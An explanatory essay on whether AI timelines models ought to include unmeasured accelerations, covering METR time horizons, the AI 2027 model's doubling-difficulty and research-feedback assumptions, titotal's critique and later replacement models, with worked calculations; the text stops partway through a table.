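# Should AI timelines models include accelerations in research speed that have never been measured?

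## What is a timelines model, and which of its parts rest on data?

A timelines model is a quantitative model that estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Its inputs are measurements of past progress, assumptions about the growth of resources such as computing power, and a definition of the milestone. Its output is a probability distribution over dates, which forecasters usually summarize with a median and an 80% interval. Some models forecast human-level AI in general. Several recent ones forecast a narrower milestone, AI that can do the programming work of a leading AI company, because their makers expect AI research to speed up from that point.

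Nobody has yet measured how fast research runs when AI does most of it, or whether an AI that can handle month-long tasks needs less further improvement to reach two-month tasks than it needed to get from one-hour to two-hour tasks. Some forecasters still include both effects in their models. Each is an unobserved dynamic, a mechanism whose size, or whose existence in the range of the forecast, no direct measurement has established. The best-known model with such dynamics accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI overtakes humans within about two years.

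### From timed tasks to a date

Most of the data behind these timelines models come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and collected data on how long skilled people take to do them. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a slow financial testing tool to run on graphics chips takes eight hours. The researchers then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve of the model's success rate against human time.

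A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses a chosen success rate. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, so it had an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person that long. The AI itself may need far less time. Horizons at an 80% success rate are four to six times shorter.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Horizons grew roughly exponentially from GPT-2 to o3, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that they doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

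The simplest timelines model extends that line until it reaches a threshold. Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees take about that long to start being useful. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours is a factor of 91, or six and a half doublings. At 207 days each, they would take 3.7 years, until the end of 2028. The paper's central estimate is mid-2029 because o3 sits somewhat above the fitted line. Its 80% interval is only about two years wide, but it reflects noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models. Most of the researchers' uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether the tasks resemble real work closely enough.

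*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a later exercise of the same kind, extends the line to a working day, week, month and year. It states that the dates hold only if the fitted trend continues, and the argument over accelerations begins with that condition.

### Growth, compute and speed

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. If a one-hour horizon doubles every six months, it reaches two hours after six months, four after twelve and eight after eighteen. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time, or less input, than the one before. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the timelines model of *AI 2027*, simulates one version of this, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 4 and the tenth about 1.7.

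Many models measure progress in effective compute rather than calendar time. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train an AI with improvements in method. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* defines it as the physical computation that a given performance would require if algorithms had not improved. If a developer trains with 2.6 times as much computing power as a year ago, using methods that are five times as efficient, effective compute has grown thirteenfold. Thomas Kwa used these two growth rates for 2026 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

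The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software progress is with AI help than without it. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the AI 2027 scenario had a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026. At that rate, a company makes as much software progress in a year as it would in eighteen months without AI help.

Uplift is the measured gain in speed or output when people use AI on given tasks. It can be large even when the multiplier is small, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on scarce chips. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might make algorithmic progress only 15% faster.

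### Three grades of support

The milestone in the April 2025 model is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic specify that the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer. The table lists the main inputs to the simpler of their two methods, which extends METR's trend, with 80% intervals in brackets.

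| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Measured |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | the same | Fitted trends, weighed by judgement |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | the same | Indirect: past price declines |
| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 to 4,000 hours) | Judged |
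| Chance that successive doublings get easier | 45% | 40% | Judged |
| Progress multiplier at the milestone | 8.5 (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 (2 to 20) | Judged |

Past horizons and past growth in computing power are the parts that forecasters can fit to data, though they still have to make some choices. METR's long-run trend gave a doubling time of seven months, the few models since 2024 gave three and a half, and another coding benchmark gave two and a half. The 4.5 months in the table is a compromise between these. The horizons also depend on the assumption that the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on a later suite of 228 tasks, finds that human time tracks difficulty well overall, with a marked kink for tasks between two and thirty minutes.

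Other components have indirect support, from data gathered in a setting that differs from the one being forecast. The price of a given AI performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark, and Lifland and Jurkovic used such figures to estimate how soon a capable but expensive coder would become cheap. Returns to research are more consequential, because they determine how much better software gets for each increase in research effort, and hence whether progress that feeds on itself speeds up or slows down. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated these returns at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, where values above 1 mean that progress accelerates. They relied mainly on past gains that human researchers made in the efficiency of AI systems. Because their range includes values below and above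 1, this evidence doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate, though they gave acceleration a probability of about 60%.

The remaining inputs are judgements. No experiment has shown what time horizon a superhuman coder needs, and the two forecasters' central values differ by a factor of about eighty. That gap is a little over six doublings, which would take about 28 months at the table's doubling time without any acceleration. Lifland's value is so high because he doubted that METR's tasks represent real work well. He thought a six-month horizon on real projects might correspond to a ten-year horizon on an extended version of the test suite. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the model relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they regard as unavoidable because the evidence does not allow a conclusive extrapolation.

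This threshold is separate from the contested accelerations, and even a straight-line extrapolation needs one. METR's choice of a month is a reasoned judgement, but still a judgement. A forecaster who removes every acceleration therefore still has a guess in the model. Leaving out time horizons doesn't remove the guesses either. Kwa's 2026 model doesn't use them, and he described the values of its eight parameters as "basically educated guesses" drawn from other models and from asking around.

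### Two separate accelerations

Forecasters often use the word "superexponential" for two independent mechanisms. Accelerating horizon growth is the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less work than the last, even if AI does nothing to speed up research. Research feedback is the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further.

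Accelerating horizon growth and research feedback can be distinguished by how each relates to effective compute. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines accelerating horizon growth as each doubling of the horizon taking a smaller increase in effective compute than the last, counted in factors of ten. The ratio between one doubling's requirement and the previous one's is the doubling difficulty growth factor, or d. At d = 1, every doubling needs the same increase, which is what exponential horizon growth means here. At d = 0.9, the value in the 2025 model's superexponential case, the second doubling needs 90% of what the first did and the third needs 81%. Research feedback makes effective compute grow faster in calendar time but doesn't change d.

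A modeller can include accelerating horizon growth without research feedback, or research feedback without accelerating horizon growth. In a May 2025 appendix, Lifland plotted the forecasts without the first, without the second, and without both. Kwa left accelerating horizon growth out of his 2026 model to be conservative, but kept research feedback. His simulations show that feedback need not produce superexponential growth. AI takes over more and more of the research in them, yet software efficiency grows slightly more slowly than an exponential, because further improvements become harder to find and the supply of people and chips eventually grows more slowly.

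The distinction has caused confusion about the 2025 model. Lifland and Jurkovic gave most of their probability to an exponential case and a superexponential case, and a little to a subexponential one. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal, points out that the simulation applies research feedback to all the cases, so the "exponential" one also accelerates over calendar time. A reader could easily mistake it for METR's straight line with a somewhat steeper slope.

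With Jurkovic's central values, a doubling takes 4.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace, but the pace rises over time. Software progress starts at about 1.1 times the 2024 pace and reaches 5.5 times that pace when the superhuman coder arrives. Growth in computing power, which accounts for the other half of progress, does not speed up. The overall pace is the average of the two, so it rises from 1.05 to 3.25 times the 2024 pace, and a doubling takes about 4.3 calendar months at first and about 1.4 near the milestone. In the superexponential case, the 10% reductions shorten doublings further. The forecasters later added a note to their table that the probabilities for the three cases apply before AI's effect on research.

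The two dynamics would also have to be measured differently. Accelerating horizon growth should show up in measured horizons, if testers can build long enough tasks. Research feedback happens inside AI companies, and there was little of it to observe until recently. In its note on the simpler model, METR gives this as the reason why a test against data from before 2026 is probably not feasible.

### The dispute from 2025 to 2026

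Lifland and Jurkovic, working with the forecasting firm FutureSearch, released their model in April 2025. With the two main forecasters' inputs, its two methods gave median dates of 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published a long critique of the model's equations, code and fit to past data. The AI Futures Project answered first in a comment and then, late in 2025, in a full reply, which defended the approach but conceded a programming error that had shifted the median by about nine months. On 31 December 2025 the group replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which still includes both accelerations. The new model uses a slightly different milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. Its median for full coding automation is three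 to five years later than the old model's, mostly because the group revised how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. In February 2026 Kwa published his simpler alternative, which has eight parameters to the new model's 33 and gives a median of 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development.

titotal's central claim is that people should not base decisions on a model without strong conceptual reasons or validation against data, and that the *AI 2027* model had neither. The AI Futures Project's is that people must make decisions that depend on these dates anyway, and that an explicit model combined with intuition serves them better than intuition alone. Kwa's position cuts across the two. He kept research feedback, but he considered the time horizon too poorly defined to settle whether its doublings get easier, and expected rough estimates of more direct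 quantities such as uplift to pin the forecast down better.

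## How do these accelerations enter the calculation, and how far do they move the date?

Lifland and Jurkovic applied the two accelerations in sequence in the horizon-extension method of their April 2025 model. They first used accelerating horizon growth to calculate how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, separated the starting horizon from the milestone. They then used research feedback to calculate how many calendar months that progress would take.

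### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes a time T, and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before it. The second takes dT, the third d²T, and n doublings together take

T + dT + d²T + … + dⁿ⁻¹T = T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d).

The right-hand side comes from multiplying the sum by d and subtracting the result from the original sum, which cancels everything except T and dⁿT. If d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds T/(1 − d), however many doublings it contains. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and at the end of that time the horizon is infinite. If d equals 1, n doublings take nT and the horizon stays finite.

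The superexponential case of the 2025 model starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, with T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, at the start of 2029. After t months, the horizon is 15 minutes divided by (1 − t/45)^6.6. The table compares this curve with an exponential curve that has the same starting point and first doubling. A working year is taken to be 2,000 hours.

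| Months after the start | Horizon at d = 1 | Horizon at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year the two horizons differ by about 20%. After three years one is a week and a half of work and the other is five years of work. Beyond 45 months the formula has no meaningful value, and when titotal entered a date in 2030, he got a complex number. He accepted that this doesn't rule the curve out, because a forecaster can treat it as an approximation over a short range, and the simulation stops once the horizon reaches the milestone.

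The horizon becomes infinite because of the particular curve the forecasters chose. Many other superexponential curves stay finite on every date. For example, if doubling times shrank only until they reached two months, growth would be superexponential at first, but the horizon would never become infinite.

What matters for the forecast is the date at which the curve crosses the threshold. Lifland's central threshold of 10 years is 20,000 working hours, which is 80,000 times the starting horizon, or 16.3 doublings. Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months is about 250 hours, or ten doublings. The formula gives these times in months, before any research feedback:

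| d | To 1.5 months | To 10 years | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (subexponential) | 71 | 168 | never |
| 1 (exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 0.95 | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 37 | 45 |

Moving d from 1 to 0.9 halves the time to reach Lifland's threshold, and the step from 0.95 to 0.9 alone removes 14 months. A low d also makes the disagreement about the threshold less important. The gap between the two forecasters' thresholds shrinks from 28 months to less than eight at d = 0.9, because the extra doublings come last and are the shortest.

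In April 2025 the forecasters used d = 0.9 in every superexponential run. titotal objected that this was one of the most influential numbers in the model, yet it had no stated uncertainty or explanation. In a May update, Lifland gave it a range and also changed when doublings start to shorten. In the original version, they shortened from the start of every superexponential run. According to titotal, only about a quarter of runs in the update began that way, and 10% were subexponential. In the rest, the horizon grew exponentially until it reached a randomly drawn length, after which doublings began to shorten.

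Delaying the onset has a large effect. One possible switch point in the update was a horizon of 0.045 months, or about seven and a half working hours. If doublings take a constant 4.5 months until the horizon reaches that length and then shorten by 10% each, the horizon reaches 10 years after about 54 months, compared with 37 if the shortening starts at once. This helps explain how Lifland could raise the chance of eventual superexponential growth from 45% to about 90% while his median moved from 2027 to 2029. He also made research feedback more complicated in the same update, so the delayed onset accounts for only part of the move.

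### Does the starting horizon matter?

The expression T/(1 − d) doesn't include the starting horizon or the threshold. titotal pointed out that, with T and d unchanged, the curve could start from a horizon of a nanosecond and still reach a horizon of a trillion years before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had run a similar test, starting the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

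The formula shows why the peak stayed so early. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds 36 doublings, for a total of 52 to reach 10 years. These take almost 20 years at d = 1, but just under 45 months at d = 0.9, only eight months longer than from 15 minutes. It seems odd for a forecast to place an AI that can do 15 minutes of work and one that can do practically nothing almost equally close to replacing programmers.

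The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon in this test should also lengthen the first doubling, so that the doubling time has fallen to today's value when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. In its view, the ease of the next doubling depends on the AI's current capability, and so on its horizon, rather than on the date. Making both changes shifts the whole curve to the right on a graph. In the group's example, the starting horizon is one millisecond and the present doubling time is five months. At d = 0.9, the first doubling would then take 40 months, and AI would need about 29 years to reach 15 minutes.

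This answers the nanosecond case. If difficulty depends on the horizon, as in the group's definition of d, then the starting horizon and the first doubling time describe the same point on a curve and have to change together. For realistic errors in the starting horizon, changing both rather than the horizon alone makes a modest difference. If the true horizon in early 2025 had been 7.5 minutes, the shifted curve would reach the milestone five months later, while changing only the starting horizon would add less than one month.

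Despite this reply, the date at which the horizon becomes infinite still depends just as much on T and d. The forecasters' 80% interval for T ran from 2.5 to 9 months, which at d = 0.9 puts the infinite horizon between 25 and 90 months away. Data constrain T to some extent, but d was a judgement.

### How research feedback compounds

The times above are months of progress at the 2024 pace. To turn them into calendar months, the 2025 model needs a progress multiplier for every point between the start and the milestone. The forecasters estimated the two ends. For Lifland these were about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the milestone, so the gain over unaided research rises from 0.1 to 7.5. The formula they intended, in the corrected note that Lifland and Jurkovic added in December 2025, interpolates this gain on a logarithmic scale:

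multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^x,

where x is the share of the required progress that developers have already made. Equal amounts of progress multiply the gain by equal factors. Going from a 10% speed-up to a 20% one takes as much progress as going from 100% to 200%, and the AI Futures Project gives this intuition as its reason for the formula. Halfway to the milestone the multiplier is 1.87, though the published code, which left out the subtraction of 1, produced 3.06.

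The model averages the multiplier with a compute term fixed at 1, because growth in computing power does not speed up. A multiplier of 3 therefore makes overall progress twice as fast as in 2024.

The simulation then advances one day at a time. In Lifland's superexponential case, the horizon needs 37 months of progress, and making the AI fast and cheap enough takes another 4, for a total of 41. On the first day the multiplier is 1.1 and the overall pace is 1.05, so one day yields 1.05 days of progress. That progress raises x very slightly, the multiplier goes up with it, and the second day yields about 1.0502 days. The daily increase is tiny, but it compounds:

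| Calendar months elapsed | Progress made, in months at the 2024 pace | Progress multiplier | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 13.3 | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 21.2 | 1.93 | 1.47 |
| 24 | 32.2 | 3.99 | 2.50 |
| 26.6 | 40.9 | 8.50 | 4.75 |

Feedback adds less than half a month of progress in the first six months. Most of its effect comes late, when the last fifth of the required progress takes a tenth of the time. The result therefore depends heavily on the multiplier at the milestone, which nobody can observe yet.

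Because x measures a share of the distance to the milestone, feedback removes the same percentage of the time however far away it is. Feedback removes 35% with Lifland's multipliers and 30% with Jurkovic's, which end at 5.5. It therefore takes more months off forecasts that put the milestone further away.

The next table combines the two dynamics, using Lifland's central values and the intended formula. The dates are counted from April 2025. They exclude the lead of companies' internal models over public ones, which the forecasters estimate at about a month, and a slowdown in progress that the code applies after 2029.

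| | Without research feedback | With research feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential horizon growth (d = 1) | 77 months: September 2031 | 50 months: June 2029 |
| Accelerating horizon growth (d = 0.9) | 41 months: September 2028 | 27 months: mid-2027 |

Together, the two dynamics bring the arrival of the superhuman coder forward by a little over four years. This is less than the sum of their separate effects, because each has less time left to remove when the other is present. Feedback saves 27 months if horizon growth is exponential but only 14 if it is superexponential (d = 0.9). Anyone who quotes a figure for one acceleration's effect therefore has to say whether the other was included.

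These results use central values, whereas the published forecasts come from thousands of runs with randomly drawn inputs. For the horizon-extension method, the AI Futures Project checked that central values give nearly the same date as the full simulation's median. The full simulation also mixes the growth cases, with 45% of the probability on d = 0.9, so the superexponential runs produce many of the early dates and the overall median falls between the two cases.

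### The 2025 replacement

By late 2025, corrections and improvements to the horizon-extension method had moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Model, which replaced that method, changed how both accelerations enter the calculation.

In the new model, d applies to effective compute rather than time, and its median value is 0.92. If the first doubling needs an increase of k factors of ten, the horizon becomes infinite after k/(1 − d) factors of ten. The sum has the same form as before, but the calendar date now depends on how fast effective compute grows.

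Suppose effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, the rate that Kwa used for 2026. A doubling that takes 4.5 months then requires effective compute to grow by 0.42 factors of ten. At d = 0.9, reaching the infinite horizon requires 4.2 factors of ten, a roughly 15,000-fold increase. Developers reach it in 45 months if growth stays at thirteenfold a year, or in 90 months if effective compute grows by half as many factors of ten each year and d is unchanged.

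The 2025 model's "months at the 2024 pace" were equivalent to effective compute, and for most of the forecast they relied on computing power continuing to grow as it had in 2024. The new model uses explicit projections of a leading company's chips and staff, both of which grow more slowly in later years.

The treatment of research feedback changed more. Previously the forecasters chose a multiplier for the milestone and drew a curve up to it. Now the multiplier is a result of the calculation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes several of the parts, and the AI Futures Project sets out how they fit together:

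- As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default, so AI reaches full automation at a finite level of ability.
- Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments a company can run. Neither is a good substitute for the other, so even unlimited coding labour leaves researchers waiting for chips.
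- Research taste determines how much each experiment is worth. It is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results.
- Research effort improves software, with each further improvement harder to find than the last. Better software raises effective compute, and the cycle starts again.

Separating coding from taste matters because AI may become good at them at different times. An AI that writes all the code lets a company run experiments faster, but the supply of chips soon limits how many it can run. After that, progress depends more on picking better experiments. The AI Futures Project asked whether improvements in taste alone could sustain an acceleration once AI does all the research, with no extra chips or further gains in coding. At the median settings they could not, since each doubling of the multiplier would take 20% longer than the last.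 In 38% of simulations, the doublings did get shorter. In the group's April 2025 model of the period after the superhuman coder, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last.

The effect on the forecast was large. With Lifland's central values and superexponential growth, the old horizon-extension model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides these five years roughly as follows:

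| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Experiment computing power as a separate input | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| Revised parameter values, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year |

The two-year item has two causes. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, with no allowance for improvements becoming harder to find. It also used much higher multipliers before the milestone, and the coding error explains only half of that difference.

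About three of the five years therefore come from how the forecasters modelled research feedback and the experiments it depends on. The group says its modelling changes altered its views more than the new evidence from 2025 did. Both models include research feedback, so its effect on the date depends on how forecasters model it as well as whether they include it.

### How sensitive are the dates?

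Several people have changed one of the accelerations in a published model and reported how the date changed. Their figures differ widely, partly because they used different models and settings.

| Model and settings | Change | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 horizon extension, Lifland's central values | d from 0.9 to 1 | Superhuman coder in September 2028 instead of January 2027 | AI Futures Project |
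| 2025 benchmarks-and-gaps method, Lifland's settings | Research feedback removed | Median for superhuman coder about 4 years later | titotal |
| AI Futures Model, Daniel Kokotajlo's settings | Exponential instead of superexponential horizon growth | Automated coder 5 years later, in 2034 | AI Futures Project |
| AI Futures Model, settings on its website | d set to 1 | Automated coder in 2042 | A reader who tried the controls |
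| AI Futures Model, other settings not listed | d varied alone | Automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2049 | METR |

The four-year figure comes from the second method in the 2025 model, called benchmarks and gaps. That method begins when AI matches the best human performance on RE-Bench, a METR set of research-engineering tasks. It extends the time horizon a short way from there, then adds estimated delays for other abilities, such as handling large codebases and working without ready-made tests. With Lifland's settings, the median was December 2028, so removing research feedback moves it to near the end of 2032. titotal ran the original code, which contained the error in the speed-up formula, so four years overstates the effect the intended formula would have had.

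The most likely date was about the same in both of titotal's runs, but he warned readers not to conclude that feedback made little difference. This pattern would appear if feedback shortened each simulated path to the milestone by a percentage. That would take only months off a two-year path but many years off a twenty-year one, so the median date would move much further than the most likely date.

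Accelerating horizon growth has little effect in the benchmarks and gaps model because that part of the calculation covers fewer than six doublings. It starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, where the forecasters put the horizon at about 2.5 hours, and ends near 100 hours. If the first doubling takes three months, the total is 16 months when every doubling takes equally long (d = 1) and 13 months when each takes 10% less time than the one before (d = 0.9). The AI Futures Project has since dropped the RE-Bench step, and its new model extrapolates the horizon all the way to the milestone.

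That is one reason d has become so influential, and the projected slowdown in chips and staff is another. At d = 0.92, the 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes to 10 years require as much effective compute as 9.3 doublings would at d = 1. With exponential growth (d = 1), developers need the other seven doublings' worth of effective compute as well, and they have to get it in later years, when the model's inputs are growing more slowly. A factor of less than two in required progress can therefore become a much larger factor in calendar time. The old horizon-extension model had a strong speed-up before the milestone to offset this, so the same change of assumption delayed the date by only 20 months.

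The 2049 at the end of Kwa's range also assumes d = 1. Three people therefore ran the AI Futures Model with exponential horizon growth and got an automated coder in 2034, 2042 and 2049. The 15-year spread must come from other inputs, such as the current doubling time and the horizon that an automated coder needs. When Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, kept exponential growth but used the faster recent pace, with the horizon doubling about every four months, his date moved from 2034 to 2030. That is within about a year of his date with superexponential growth.

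Kokotajlo also doubted that he should hold the other inputs fixed. He argued that a forecaster who gives up superexponential growth is interpreting time horizons differently, and might then choose a different horizon for the automated coder. The dispute over the nanosecond start involved the same problem, because a test changed only one of the inputs that together described a curve. The range from 2028 to 2049 shows how strongly the program responds to d when the other inputs stay fixed. A forecaster who changed their mind about d and then reconsidered the threshold and the doubling time might move the date by much less.

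## What reasons are there, without data, to expect acceleration?

In late 2025 the AI Futures Project accepted that the recent speed-up in time horizons was weak evidence for accelerating horizon growth. It said it relied more on two conceptual arguments, one about AI that outperforms people on tasks of any length and the other about skills that long tasks share. The case for research feedback rests on a separate argument, drawn from growth economics, that includes an equation and a definite condition for acceleration.

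The forecasters have dropped one argument for acceleration. Their April 2025 write-up suggested that horizon growth would look more superexponential if one allowed for companies releasing models sooner after training. Grok 3 came out about a month after its initial training, whereas GPT-4 reportedly took seven months. titotal pointed out that this adjustment has the opposite effect. If older models waited longer for release, the time between finishing an older model and a newer one was longer than the time between their releases, so recent progress was slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

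### Infinite horizons

Kwa and colleagues made the infinite-horizon argument in the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, and the AI Futures Project broadly adopted it. For an 80% horizon, it has four steps:

1. Developers will eventually build an AI that succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of every length that people can complete.
2. Testers measure a task's length by the time people need for it, so this AI has an infinite horizon.
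3. Developers can build it with a finite amount of effective compute.
4. An exponential curve is finite at every finite amount of effective compute, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

The last step is mathematically sound. The group expects the AI to arrive eventually because it thinks people are nowhere near the limit of coding ability, so an AI could become better than people at planning long projects and catching mistakes.

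Whether such an AI has an infinite horizon depends on what "length" means. If it means a task's intrinsic difficulty, measured for example by counting steps or subtasks, some tasks would be too hard for any AI and every horizon would be finite. If it means human working time, the AI only has to do what people can do, so its horizon could be infinite.

titotal objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would be a task that a person could finish only in infinite time. The definition doesn't require such a task, though. It requires that the AI's success rate never drop below 80% at any length. The horizon is still a strange quantity to extrapolate so far. In titotal's description, a thousand-year task is one that would occupy an immortal computer science graduate, working without help from other people or AI, for a thousand years. The longest tasks in METR's original suite took people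 about 30 hours.

The argument depends on measuring ability in human time, and the AI Futures Project doesn't expect every measure of ability to accelerate. Its best guess is that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, will rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. AI could therefore improve steadily on that index while its time horizon grew faster and faster. The acceleration would come partly from the unit of measurement, but it would still matter for the forecast because the forecasters use a time horizon as the threshold for automating coding.

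### Does success have to fall with length?

Current AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks. The April 2025 write-up, which titotal quotes, conceded that the horizon would never become infinite if this decline continued, and noted that people's success rates also fall with length. The AI Futures Project later considered three cases for an AI that is better than people at long tasks. If its success rate rises with length, or falls but levels off above 80%, its horizon is infinite. If the rate drops below 80% at some enormous length, the horizon is finite. The group considered the last case much less likely but did not rule it out.

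Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Its success rate falls to 80% on tasks that take 223 hours, so that is its 80% time horizon. If developers halve the error rate, the horizon doubles to 446 hours, and it stays finite however many times they halve it. The horizon can become infinite only if mistakes stop accumulating, perhaps because longer tasks give the AI more chances to find and fix them. This is easier to imagine under the group's definition of success, which requires the AI to work as fast as a typical employee and to use computing power in proportion to the people it replaces, so a longer task comes with more time and computing power.

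Lifland tested the idea on human coders who work 100 times as fast as normal. If their performance involved no luck, they would finish every task in a hundredth of the usual time, and their horizon would be infinite. With luck involved, they could still make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and the coders can tell when they have succeeded, their chance of at least one success is

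1 − (1 − p)^100.

This exceeds 80% whenever p is above about 1.6%. Lifland expected that AI would eventually resemble coders working a million times faster, in which case p would only have to exceed 1.6 in a million. The exercise made him more confident that horizons will become infinite.

It works only if p stays above some minimum at every task length. If the coders make fatal mistakes at the rate in the example above, a single attempt at a task of about 4,100 hours has a 1.6% chance of success. Working 100 times as fast therefore extends their horizon from 223 hours to 4,100, a factor of 18, and working a million times as fast extends it by a factor of 60. Speed alone does not make the horizon infinite, so the outcome still depends on whether mistakes accumulate.

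Whether an infinite horizon is plausible also depends on how human task times are defined. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that METR's times come from people who succeeded. If one person in 10,000 can do a task in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. An AI that completes such tasks 30% of the time then has a 50% horizon of less than an hour, even though it outperforms almost everyone. Lifland preferred to use the time a typical person for the job would need, assuming that they would finish eventually, if necessary by trying every strategy. This definition makes an infinite horizon more plausible, but it is further from anything METR has measured.

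### From an eventual asymptote to the next few years

Even if every premise holds, the argument doesn't establish how much effective compute the AI needs. Horizons could grow exponentially for thirty years and then rise much more steeply. In April 2025, the forecasters wrote that it was unclear how much the argument supported acceleration in the range they were forecasting.

The AI Futures Project replied that such an abrupt change is conceivable but unlikely, and that the acceleration should become noticeable earlier. Lifland told AXRP that, in a gradual change, AI's success rate should fall more gently with task length as AI gets better at long tasks, until it no longer drops below 80% at any length. He added that this flattening doesn't seem to have started. His expectation of a gradual change is reasonable, but it is an additional premise, and the case for acceleration in the next few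 years depends on it.

One reader of the group's reply, who works on AI safety, thought current AI designs would more likely than not need at least one more breakthrough before they could handle very long projects. An infinite horizon could still come eventually, but the waiting time for a breakthrough is very uncertain, and a curve based on effective compute does not include it.

The group also makes the argument for horizons that become enormous but stay finite. A forecaster estimates from other evidence, such as revenue trends, how much effective compute a vastly superhuman AI will need. They then guess its horizon, perhaps a million years, and check whether exponential growth could reach it in time. Going from 15 minutes to a million working years takes 33 doublings, or about 12 years at 4.5 months per doubling and 19 years at seven months. Exponential growth is therefore fast enough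 for someone who expects this AI in twenty years but too slow for someone who expects it within a decade. Because the expected date is an input, a forecaster who infers acceleration this way can't use it as independent support for an early date.

### Long tasks share skills

Lifland's other argument does concern the path to the asymptote. He divides the skills behind a task into specialised knowledge and what he calls long-horizon agency, which includes making plans, breaking work into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. A one-minute task mostly requires knowing a particular fact or command. On a year-long project, people divide the work, attempt a part, and try again or change the plan if it fails.

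A long project requires noticing mistakes many times, so getting better at this helps throughout the project. It also helps with other long projects, whereas the knowledge needed for one short task may be useless for another. Lifland concludes that going from a time horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 should take a smaller increase in effective compute than going from one minute to two. He told AXRP that he had found it hard to state this intuition rigorously.

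One weakness of the comparison is that it supports a single drop in difficulty better than a continuing one. Suppose a doubling takes one unit of effort when it depends on knowledge and half a unit when it depends on planning. As tasks get longer, the effort per doubling falls from one unit to a half, then stops falling once only planning matters. With a constant d of 0.9, the effort must keep falling, to a half after about seven doublings, a quarter after thirteen and an eighth after twenty. Lifland adds that doublings must eventually get easier if horizons are to become infinite, but this relies on the infinite-horizon argument again.

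To quantify his intuition, Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of several increases in horizon without first checking what his estimates implied for d. The AI Futures Project published the resulting values of d, which the table converts into relative difficulty, assuming a 40-hour working week and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Increases compared | Implied d | Cost of the longer-task increase, relative to the other | The same at d = 0.92 |
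|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 weeks, against 1 to 4 hours | 0.93 | 68% | 64% |
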